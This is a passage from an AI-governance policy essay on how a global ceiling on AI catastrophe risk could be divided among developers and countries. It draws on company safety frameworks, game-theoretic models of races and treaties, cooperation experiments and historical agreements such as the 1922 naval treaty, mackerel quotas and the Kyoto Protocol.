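When the country's share is divided in proportion to computing power, a company gains nothing by splitting in two, because the halves together have the same number of chips as the whole. If the three developers own 60%, 30% and 10% of the country's AI chips, they receive 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. Regulators can also count chips easily. But a developer could get more permitted risk by buying more chips, so a rule meant to restrain AI development would encourage companies to build up the capacity for it. If the smallest developer doubled its stock, its share would rise from 0.6 to about 1.1, and its rivals would have to buy more chips to protect their own shares.

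A government could also favour the developers whose systems would benefit the public most. These benefits are hard to estimate, and a system adds less when a similar one is already available. Suppose one medical AI system would bring benefits worth 100, and a second, nearly as good, would add only 10 once the first was available. Each developer could truthfully say that its system would bring benefits of about 100 on its own. The government would have to decide which application to consider first, and that choice would largely determine who received the allowance.

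An auction would spare officials from judging benefits, but a leading company might buy allowances only to keep others out. Suppose the leading company would earn $50 billion as the only supplier, but it and a new rival would earn $15 billion each if they competed. The rival would pay up to $15 billion for an allowance. The leading company would pay up to $35 billion to stop the rival from getting it, even if it had no use for the allowance. Governments could limit how much any one bidder may hold, as some do when they auction radio frequencies.

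Under all four methods, earlier companies may already hold the whole share when a newcomer arrives. The EU's carbon market keeps a reserve of free allowances for new industrial plants. Bloc A could likewise hold back 1 in 10,000 from its share of 6 in 10,000, or let every allowance expire after two years. Short-lived allowances would suit an industry that changes quickly, but they would be awkward for a developer whose published model will remain dangerous for twenty years.

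### Why a limit on each system is not enough

Regulators may prefer to avoid these disputes by setting the same limit for every system, but the total risk can then grow as developers release more systems. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and developers release 20 systems a year, each at the limit. After ten years, there will be 200 systems. If their risks add up, the total is 1 in 500, which is twice the three blocs' ceiling of 1 in 1,000. To stay within that ceiling, the world could have only 100 such systems, or the limit for each of the 200 would have to fall to 1 in 200,000.

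A limit per system also depends on what counts as a system. A developer could divide one risky product into several specialised models that customers recombine, or release a series of updates and assess only the change in each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new and updated systems, but only where an existing report on safeguards does not already address the risks. This saves work when several models share the same protections, but it also means that nobody has to assess whether ten models behind those protections are more dangerous than one. Anthropic's policy comes closer to a company-wide total, because it requires regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models.

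Radiation protection limits both the dose from each source and the total dose a person receives. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, not counting natural background radiation and medical treatment. A millisievert measures radiation dose according to the harm it is likely to do. On the usual assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, 1 millisievert carries about a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventually causing a fatal cancer.

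Regulators then set a lower limit, called a dose constraint, for each source. In Britain, planners may assume no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year from a new source and 0.5 from a whole site. Someone exposed to three new sources at the constraint would receive 0.9 millisieverts, just within the overall limit, and a fourth would bring the dose to 1.2. Doses rarely add up this way, because they fall with distance and few people live close enough to several sources to receive the maximum from each.

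Distance would not protect anyone in this way from a global AI catastrophe. Every system that could cause one endangers everybody, so all 200 systems in the example count towards each person's total. If regulators let each AI system use 30% of the ceiling, as a British source may use 30% of the dose limit, four systems at that level would together exceed the ceiling. A constraint on each system would therefore work only if regulators also limited the number of systems or tightened the constraint as the number grew.

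Nuclear workers have a higher limit, averaging 20 millisieverts a year over five years with no more than 50 in any one year. Many of them wear badges that record the dose they receive, whatever its source. This lets an employer check the total directly, even if the estimate for one source was wrong. An AI regulator would have no comparable way to measure total risk and would have to add up estimates.

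Another part of radiation protection would transfer more easily to AI. Operators must keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even when the doses are already below the constraint. A similar rule could require an AI developer with an allowance of 1 in 100,000 to adopt any cheap safeguard that would reduce its risk to half of that. The unused half would give everyone some protection against errors in the risk estimates.

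### Budgets inside a single developer

Some AI researchers have proposed dividing risk even further, within one company or one system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that it can divide among capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding could accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers.

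The developer then translates each part of the budget into things it can measure. In an invented example from the paper, a developer wants to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If its model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, the developer must reach a specified level of security. The developer's risk tolerance and the model's capability together determine the minimum safeguard, and a developer that can't meet it must put development on hold. Campos and colleagues expect capability to be the main thing developers can adjust, because few safeguards work against the gravest risks.

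A developer cannot always adjust one capability without affecting others, because training that improves a model's general reasoning may help with both hacking and biology. The larger difficulty is that the paper defines tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, but then describes how a single developer could use it. One of its examples is a 10% yearly chance that an AI model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each adopted that figure and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 41% a year. The paper says regulators should ideally set the tolerance, but they would still have to divide it among the companies.

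*CENTRY* sets separate risk limits for an AI system's data, hardware and models, and a part below its limit cannot make up for a part above its limit. If the limits are 3, 2 and 5, a system with risks of 4, 1 and 3 would need correction because its data exceeds the limit, even though its total risk of 8 is below the combined limit of 10. Separate limits help engineers find what to fix. They are less useful for capping the probability of catastrophe, because the paper defines risk as expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion and a certain loss of $10 million have the same expected harm, but only the first is a risk of catastrophe.

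The three component risks are also generally impossible to observe directly. *CENTRY*'s method estimates them from how the system interacts with its surroundings, and its guarantees depend on those estimates being well calibrated. Ordinary behaviour may reveal a fault that causes frequent small errors, but it is little evidence about a disaster that would happen once in 10,000 cases.

The amount of evidence also varies between dangers. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at least some of the time, using a fixed amount of computation. No model had done so before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was later credited with 6 of 10.

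The proposed statistical rule needs fixing. It would trigger safeguards when the lower end of a confidence interval rises above zero, a threshold meant to keep one lucky success from triggering them. But under the method the paper specifies, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The broader idea is still usable because outside testers can repeat the simulation on any company's model.

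The paper sets no minimum standard for biological weapons because the evidence is too limited. For AI that automates AI research, it bases its standard on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A developer that spread its risk budget over all three dangers would have a guess for biological weapons, a measure of speed for automated AI research and a rough number for the third danger, and adding these together would not give a probability of catastrophe.

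A common standard would not cap the total either. By the paper's illustrative figures, to keep the added harm from a model with these hacking skills below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce access to about 1.5% of what the public would otherwise have. If ten developers each did this, the added harm could still reach $10 billion a year.

### Judging a model against what others have released

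Some companies judge their models partly by what their competitors have done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a marginal-risk clause for cases in which another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The framework concerns harms such as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, it may weaken its own safeguards in that area on three conditions:

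- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

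The clause makes much more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If terrorists can already download a dangerous model for free, a second model that is harder to misuse may give them little extra help. With loss of control, a rival's uncontrolled system doesn't replace OpenAI's, which adds its own chance of disaster unless both would fail for the same reason. Yet the clause covers every capability the framework tracks, including AI self-improvement.

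Small increases can add up to a risk above the ceiling if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the world's risk is 5 in 10,000, half the three blocs' ceiling, and developers regard an increase of up to 10% as not meaningful. Seven releases that each add 10% bring the risk to 9.7 in 10,000, and the eighth brings it to 10.7, above the ceiling. After 25 releases it is 54 in 10,000, more than five times the ceiling, although every developer has kept to the rule.

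A fixed baseline would prevent this. If developers had to compare the world's total risk after each release with the original 5 in 10,000, and could not let it rise by more than half, the fifth release would break the rule. Raman and colleagues advise companies to judge "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk against appropriate base cases. In this example, the choice of base case determines whether the fifth release is allowed.

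Companies already use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind compares the harm with what would happen without generative AI, according to a September 2025 version of its threshold quoted by Anterola and colleagues. A developer cannot call its model harmless just because last year's models were equally dangerous. But under OpenAI's clause, competitors' behaviour can affect how strong the safeguards for a dangerous model must be.

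Anthropic has no equivalent formula in its main policy, but it also makes some of its precautions depend on other companies. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits to some of the stricter measures only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. The policy concerns the gravest harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

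The difference is clearest for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make even well-resourced attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe. On its own, Anthropic promises to cover more of the likely routes to such weapons with protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

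### The case against holding back alone

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if a careful company paused development to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Google DeepMind likewise states that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

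Whether this is right depends on how much extra risk the other companies would take. Suppose a careful developer poses a risk of 1 in 10,000 and two rivals pose 4 in 10,000 each, for a total of 9 in 10,000. If the careful developer stops and the rivals carry on as before, the total falls to 8. If its customers and staff move to the rivals and each rival's risk rises to 4.6, the total rises to 9.2, so stopping has slightly increased the risk. If each rival's risk rises only to 4.2, the total falls to 8.4 and stopping has helped. Anthropic claims only that stopping could make the world less safe, and says that the situation had not yet arisen when it published the July 2026 version of its policy.

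The argument is strongest for the careful developer, because stopping would remove little risk. One of the rivals would remove 4 in 10,000 by stopping, so the other companies would have to become much more dangerous to cancel that out. But the rivals can use the same argument, and if all three accept it, the total stays at 9 in 10,000, even though each might prefer a joint halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by AI governance researchers, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still concludes that honesty about these limits is better than promises a company would not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

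Companies sometimes pause training or releases on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and that its largest planned run of advanced training remained on hold. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing release mainly limits misuse by outsiders, because a company can still lose control of a model that only its own staff use.

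Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and is not a fixed probability. That supports attributing risk to each developer according to its own conduct, but it doesn't show how the others would respond if one of them stopped. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for leading companies to act together on the pace of development, and for governments to change the companies' incentives and help monitor them.

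Binding shares would weaken the case against one developer holding back alone. If the two rivals each had a firm limit of 4 in 10,000, they could take on the careful developer's customers only by making their systems safer in other ways. The total risk would then fall from 9 to 8 in 10,000 when the careful developer stopped. Its government could undo this reduction by giving the unused allowance to another company, so a developer that wanted its restraint to lower the total would need the right to cancel its allowance.

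## Whether any division could last

A division of a risk budget is stable if no party gains by exceeding its share, leaving the agreement or forcing a new division. Contracts within a country need not pass this test, because a court can order people to keep them. No court could order the United States or China to give up an AI system, so a treaty between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to breaking it.

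### When a party keeps to its share

Suppose a party could gain g by taking more risk than its share allows. This would raise the probability of catastrophe by Δ, and a catastrophe would cost that party L. If nobody would punish it, the party has a reason to keep to its share only if

g < Δ × L

Bloc A in the three-bloc example has 350 million people. If a catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth and Bloc A values each of its citizens' lives at $10 million, its loss, L, is $3,500 trillion. A training run that exceeds Bloc A's share of the risk limit by 1 in 10,000 adds an expected loss of $350 billion for Bloc A. If the run would earn $200 billion, Bloc A is better off holding back, even without a treaty. If it would earn $1 trillion, Bloc A gains by breaking the limit, although the expected loss to the whole world is about $8.1 trillion.

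The incentive is far weaker for smaller catastrophes. If a catastrophe killed a million people, spread evenly over the world, Bloc A would lose about 43,000 citizens, and its expected loss from the same run would be only $43 million. Companies also have less at stake than states. A developer worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in a catastrophe faces an expected loss of $100 million, so its government could not rely on the company's self-interest.

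Each party would use its own estimate of Δ. If Bloc A's government thought the assessors had overstated the danger a hundredfold, the expected loss from the run would fall from $350 billion to $3.5 billion. Penalties can make up some of the difference. If the other parties would detect a breach with probability d and impose a penalty F, the condition becomes g < ΔL + dF. Even if Bloc A accepted the assessors' estimate, a 50% chance of detection would deter the $1 trillion run only if the penalty exceeded $1.3 trillion.

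A country that emits too much carbon bears only part of the damage, but a state that causes an AI catastrophe may destroy itself along with everyone else. Governments that believe in this danger therefore have a stronger reason to limit AI risk than to limit emissions.

Other countries also have decades to respond when one country emits too much carbon. Excess AI risk shows up only in assessors' estimates until a catastrophe happens, and by then it is too late to respond.

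Taking more risk in retaliation would be a poor punishment. If Bloc B added a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $350 billion for Bloc A but $1.4 trillion for Bloc B, which has four times as many people. Marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards after a rival does, are a mild form of this response. A threat to withhold AI chips is more credible because carrying it out does not endanger the country making the threat.

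### Agreements without an enforcer

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used two models to study how much countries can achieve when nobody can enforce their agreements. In the first, countries decide whether to sign an agreement, knowing how signatories and non-signatories will then behave. In the second, countries meet repeatedly and can punish one that cheats, but only with punishments they would still want to carry out when the time came. Both models suggest that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

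In a simplified example, ten identical countries can each reduce a global risk at a cost of 25, and each reduction is worth 10 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country would act alone, because it would pay 25 for a benefit of 10. Three could agree to act, because each would receive 30 and pay 25. None of the three would gain by leaving, because the other two would then receive only 20 each and would stop. A fourth member would leave, because it would receive 40 and pay 25 if it stayed, a net gain of 15, but would receive 30 and pay nothing if it left. The stable agreement therefore has three members and gives the ten countries a total net gain of 225, compared with 750 if all ten took part.

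With the same numbers but only three countries, all three would sign. AI starts closer to this favourable case because a few countries produce most of the advanced systems, but it will move further from it as more countries acquire them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a leading state may have enough at stake to pay for some safety measures whatever others do. They add that such states could still drive a race if they don't coordinate.

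Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a successful treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require substantial changes. Efforts to achieve one of these goals often undermine another. For example, a harsh penalty for cheating may lead countries to stay out or to insist on limits so loose that they never face it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, managed all three. It banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply. Barrett acknowledges that conditions were unusually good, because substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable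 model.

### How a race rewards carelessness

Being first may be worth much more than the ordinary profit from an AI system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

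A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

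s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would choose complete safety. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five would reduce that chance to 20%. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how a larger number of hostile competitors can push all of them towards danger.

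The model can also be used to test whether a safety agreement would hold. If the five hostile teams agreed on nearly complete safety, a team that secretly cut its safety by ε would gain about 0.5ε and lose 0.2ε, so the gain from cheating would be about two and a half times the loss. With two teams, the gain and the loss would be equal.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two hostile teams with μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who sees how close its rival is cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions at low enmity, and they warn that secrecy can obstruct the trust an agreement needs. A treaty could reduce both problems by letting assessors see each developer's capabilities and publish only whether it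 has kept to its share.

### Experiments with a shared loss

Economists and psychologists have tested cooperation of this kind with real money. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

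Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A student who paid an equal share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each student could expect to keep €36 in the 10% version, so not paying was sensible. In the 90% version each could expect to keep only €4, so cooperation was clearly better for everyone, but half of the groups still failed.

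The risks in an AI budget may be far below 10%. Governments also have much more to lose than €40, and unlike Milinski's students, they can talk, threaten and inspect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small probabilities weaken cooperation than it is of how often a treaty would fail.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups can avoid a shared loss when they do not know how much they must contribute. Groups of ten players could buy chips, and if the group bought fewer than a threshold number, each player lost €15. When players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

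The stability condition explains the result. The most expensive chips cost €1 each and returned 5 cents to the buyer, so a player saved 95 cents by not buying one. If the group needed exactly 150 chips and had just enough, buying one fewer would cost that player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying one fewer raised the chance of that loss by only about 1 percentage point, an expected cost of 15 cents, which was less than the 95 cents saved.

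*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg with narrower ranges. No group avoided the loss when the range was 135–165 or 140–160, but four of ten did when it was 145–155. The expected cost of a missing chip was about 50 cents for the widest range, 75 cents for the middle one and €1.50 for the narrowest. It exceeded the 95 cents saved only for the narrowest range.

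A probability ceiling has no natural threshold of this kind. If the parties agree on 10 in 10,000, an eleventh chance in 10,000 adds the same danger as the tenth. They could create an artificial threshold by agreeing that any breach brings an automatic penalty, but uncertain risk estimates would make it unclear whether a state had crossed it. A state that might be at 8 or 14 in 10,000 could hope that assessors would find it within the limit.

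Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether a warning can restore cooperation that has started to fail. Their 240 participants played in groups of six, and the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the warning with the narrower range increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent the loss. An alarming AI incident might likewise do little to preserve a treaty if governments still disagreed about how close they had come to catastrophe.

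### The naval ratios of 1922

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries divided a limit on battleships and other capital ships, which anyone could count. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American proposal started from the ships that each navy had or was building, so the result was a form of grandfathering. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60%, partly in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to add to most of their fortifications in the western Pacific.

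The limits on battleships lasted 14 years. The treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed to build cruisers until a second treaty in 1930 limited those too. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain. It then gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

Japan had arguably benefited from the lower ratio, because American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's by far more than five to three. This was one reason the navy minister had accepted the treaty. But many Japanese officers saw the ratio as humiliating as well as dangerous. A rising power may therefore reopen a division that serves its interests if the shares seem to make its lower rank permanent.

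Two years' notice of withdrawal gave other navies time to respond, because a battleship took several years to build. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. An AI treaty with the same notice period could leave the other parties too far behind to catch up if the departing state used those years to prepare.

### Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic

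Fishing states in the north-east Atlantic receive the same scientific advice on how much mackerel they can safely catch in total, but they have not agreed on how to divide the catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea advised catching no more than about 174,000 tonnes in 2026. The states are likely to catch about 400,000 tonnes, 2.3 times as much, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026). Each government can accept the advice as a limit for the whole region while claiming a share that leaves too little for the others.

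Sharing the mackerel catch became harder in the late 2000s, when the fish moved into Icelandic waters and Iceland, a newcomer, began to claim a large share of a fishery that others had already divided. In 2014 Iceland set its own quota of 147,547 tonnes without an agreement with the other states (IceNews, *Iceland sets mackerel quota*, 2014). Ten years later, Norway, the Faroe Islands and the United Kingdom agreed on quotas (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). Such a deal can settle its members' shares, but it cannot cap the total catch while Iceland, Greenland, the European Union and Russia also fish.

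The mackerel catch advice for 2027 is just under 352,000 tonnes, about double the figure for 2026, because the spawning stock has risen above a precautionary limit (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). That is still 11% below the expected catch for 2026. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that British fishermen and processors welcomed the increase but urged a wider international agreement. Governments that ignored the earlier advice can now excuse themselves by saying it was too strict. An AI developer that exceeded its share could do the same if assessors later lowered their risk estimates, even if it had been reckless on the evidence available at the time.

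Some states have started to put pressure on those outside an agreement. In June 2026 the EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland extended new mackerel restrictions to their own jurisdictions and closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the agreed limit (Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel*, 2026). Countries that make AI chips or host data centres could similarly refuse to serve a developer outside an AI treaty. But the mackerel dispute has lasted well over a decade even though mackerel can be weighed, so better measurement alone would not make countries accept their shares of AI risk.

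### From Kyoto to Paris

The United States, the Kyoto Protocol's largest emitter, helped negotiate the treaty in 1997 but announced in 2001, before it took effect, that it would not ratify. Canada and Japan then made their own ratification conditional on more generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. According to Barrett, granting this credit kept them in the treaty but weakened it.

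Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30% above that target. The protocol's main penalty could not force Canada to comply. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but its limit for that period also required its agreement, so it could demand a looser limit, carry the penalty forward or leave. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, while Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused new limits for the years after 2012.

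Other members could also bar a violator from trading emission allowances, but barring a large seller would have raised the price for every member that bought them. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over American steel tariffs. In 2003 the EU prepared to retaliate under World Trade Organization rules with tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit. The United States dropped its own tariffs before the EU's took effect.

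Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own pledge rather than receiving a share of a global total. Nearly every country joined, but the United States has left twice, in 2020 and again in January 2026. UNEP compared the promised cuts with those needed to meet the agreed temperature goal and found that the pledges fall far short. Similarly, in the threshold experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review, when players were unsure of the threshold, they pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then contributed less than they had pledged.

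### What reopens a division

The three histories and the models suggest four pressures that could reopen a division of AI risk: newcomers, rapid changes in capability, revised estimates and unequal gains. The table applies them to the three blocs, starting from a total risk at the ceiling of 10 in 10,000.

| Change | Grandfathered shares | Equal per-capita shares | Even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer brings the rest of the world's risk from 1 to 3 | 2 over its share of 1 | Within its share of 7.8 | Within its share of 4.4 |
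| Bloc B's assessed risk doubles and the parties recalculate shares | Bloc A loses 1.4 | No change | Bloc A loses 0.7 |
| Bloc A must cut its present risk of 6 | No cut | Cut of 5.6 | Cut of 2.8 |

*All figures are in 10,000.*

Grandfathering is the method most vulnerable to newcomers, who would be in Iceland's position. Equal shares leave room for the rest of the world as a group, unless its governments have sold their allowances, but they do not help a small country with a large AI company. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people, so its share would be roughly 1 in 700,000. A blend has the same weakness unless the parties also keep a reserve for newcomers.

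Rapid changes in capability strain different divisions in different ways. Under grandfathering, a country that catches up will demand a larger share, as Japan did. Updating the shares would meet that demand but reward recent risk-taking. Equal shares do not change when a developer catches up. But if AI becomes more profitable, each unit of permitted risk becomes more valuable, and a country with a very small share has more to gain by leaving.

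A revision that raised every party's risk tenfold would leave grandfathered shares unchanged but require everyone to cut by 90%. If assessors revise only one bloc's risk, as in the table, grandfathered shares change too, so a scientific dispute becomes a dispute about entitlements, which equal shares avoid. Under any of the rules, though, a new estimate could suggest that one party has been over its limit for years. The others might then call their own restraint pointless, as some American researchers did over Mars in 1967.

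Equal shares would be hardest to sustain when gains are unequal, because Bloc A would have to give up the most and has the fewest people to protect. For a country of 10 million people, an added risk of 1 in 10,000 means an expected loss of only $10 billion, so a small state with a leading developer would have the weakest reason to hold back.

Grandfathering would therefore be the easiest division to start, but the most likely to face a challenge as other countries catch up. Equal shares would suit newcomers, but Bloc A might never join. A blend of the two would weaken both objections but remove neither, and the parties could renegotiate its weighting whenever the balance of power changed.

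### Dividing computing power instead

The parties could divide something measurable, such as the computing power used to train AI. Inspectors can find large data centres and check chips, so they would see a breach before it caused harm. The limit would also have a clear threshold, even if there were no clear point at which AI becomes dangerous.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose limits of this kind as part of a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 leading AI chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in a monitored facility. The upper limit on training is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in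 early 2025.

Computing power does not reflect a developer's precautions, and it becomes a less reliable measure of risk over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it. The parties would have to keep lowering the limits, eventually to the level of consumer computers, or restrict research into more efficient methods.

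For this reason, the proposal would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial but argue that a limit on computing power cannot hold otherwise. Navies similarly shifted from battleships to cruisers after a treaty limited only battleships. States would also still have to agree on how to divide the permitted computing power, unless they set the same limit for every training run and did not cap the number of runs.

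### One project or a halt

A joint project would avoid dividing risk among rival developers. Armstrong and colleagues consider merging teams the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors, and in their model a single team has no reason to cut safety to win. The members would still have to divide control and profits. They would also share knowledge that any of them could use to leave and finish the work alone, and there would be no independent competitor to expose the project's mistakes.

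Governments have failed to agree on such an arrangement before. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. A state behind in AI could raise the same objection if the leading state kept its best models while the joint project began.

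A universal halt gives every party the same share of new risk, which is zero. This removes the argument over ratios but preserves existing differences, because countries that already have advanced models could keep using them. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts training and research, possibly for decades, until experts agree that they can align superintelligent AI with human interests. An executive council, initially made up of those two countries, would run the agreement. The coalition would use sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures against states that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

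They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. They also accept that a halt could fail because of countries outside it or secret state projects, and that governments currently lack the political will to adopt one.

Whether governments would keep to a halt depends mostly on what they believe about the danger. If Bloc A thought its next system had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss to its own citizens would be $350 trillion, about three times the world's annual output, so no plausible profit would justify the risk. If it thought the chance was 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $350 billion, and being the only country with such a system might well be worth more. Bloc A would also have less reason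 to hold back if it expected a rival to build an equally dangerous system soon afterwards.

The United States and China agree on some AI risks, but their agreement is weakest on systems that their operators cannot control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, identifies four shared concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, which it describes as the most debated. It also finds that several governments are converging on 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training calculations as the point where a model deserves special scrutiny. That is at least 100 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

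### What outsiders could check in late 2026

Any of these agreements would require far more inspection than existed in late 2026. An American executive order signed in June directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. According to GCSP, the order rejects mandatory licensing. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release, and national rules require developers to report serious incidents quickly. California and New York also require companies to report certain incidents.

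Some companies gave outside evaluators deeper access, as Anthropic did with METR. That access may be enough for an evaluator to judge one developer, but a rival government could not check the judgment for itself because most of the key evidence was redacted.

None of these arrangements lets the United States inspect Chinese developers or China inspect American ones. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Both countries want to keep those models from the same third parties, so such a protocol could work without either revealing how dangerous its own systems were. To enforce shares of a risk budget, however, each would have to let the other's inspectors, or assessors both trusted, examine its most valuable technology.
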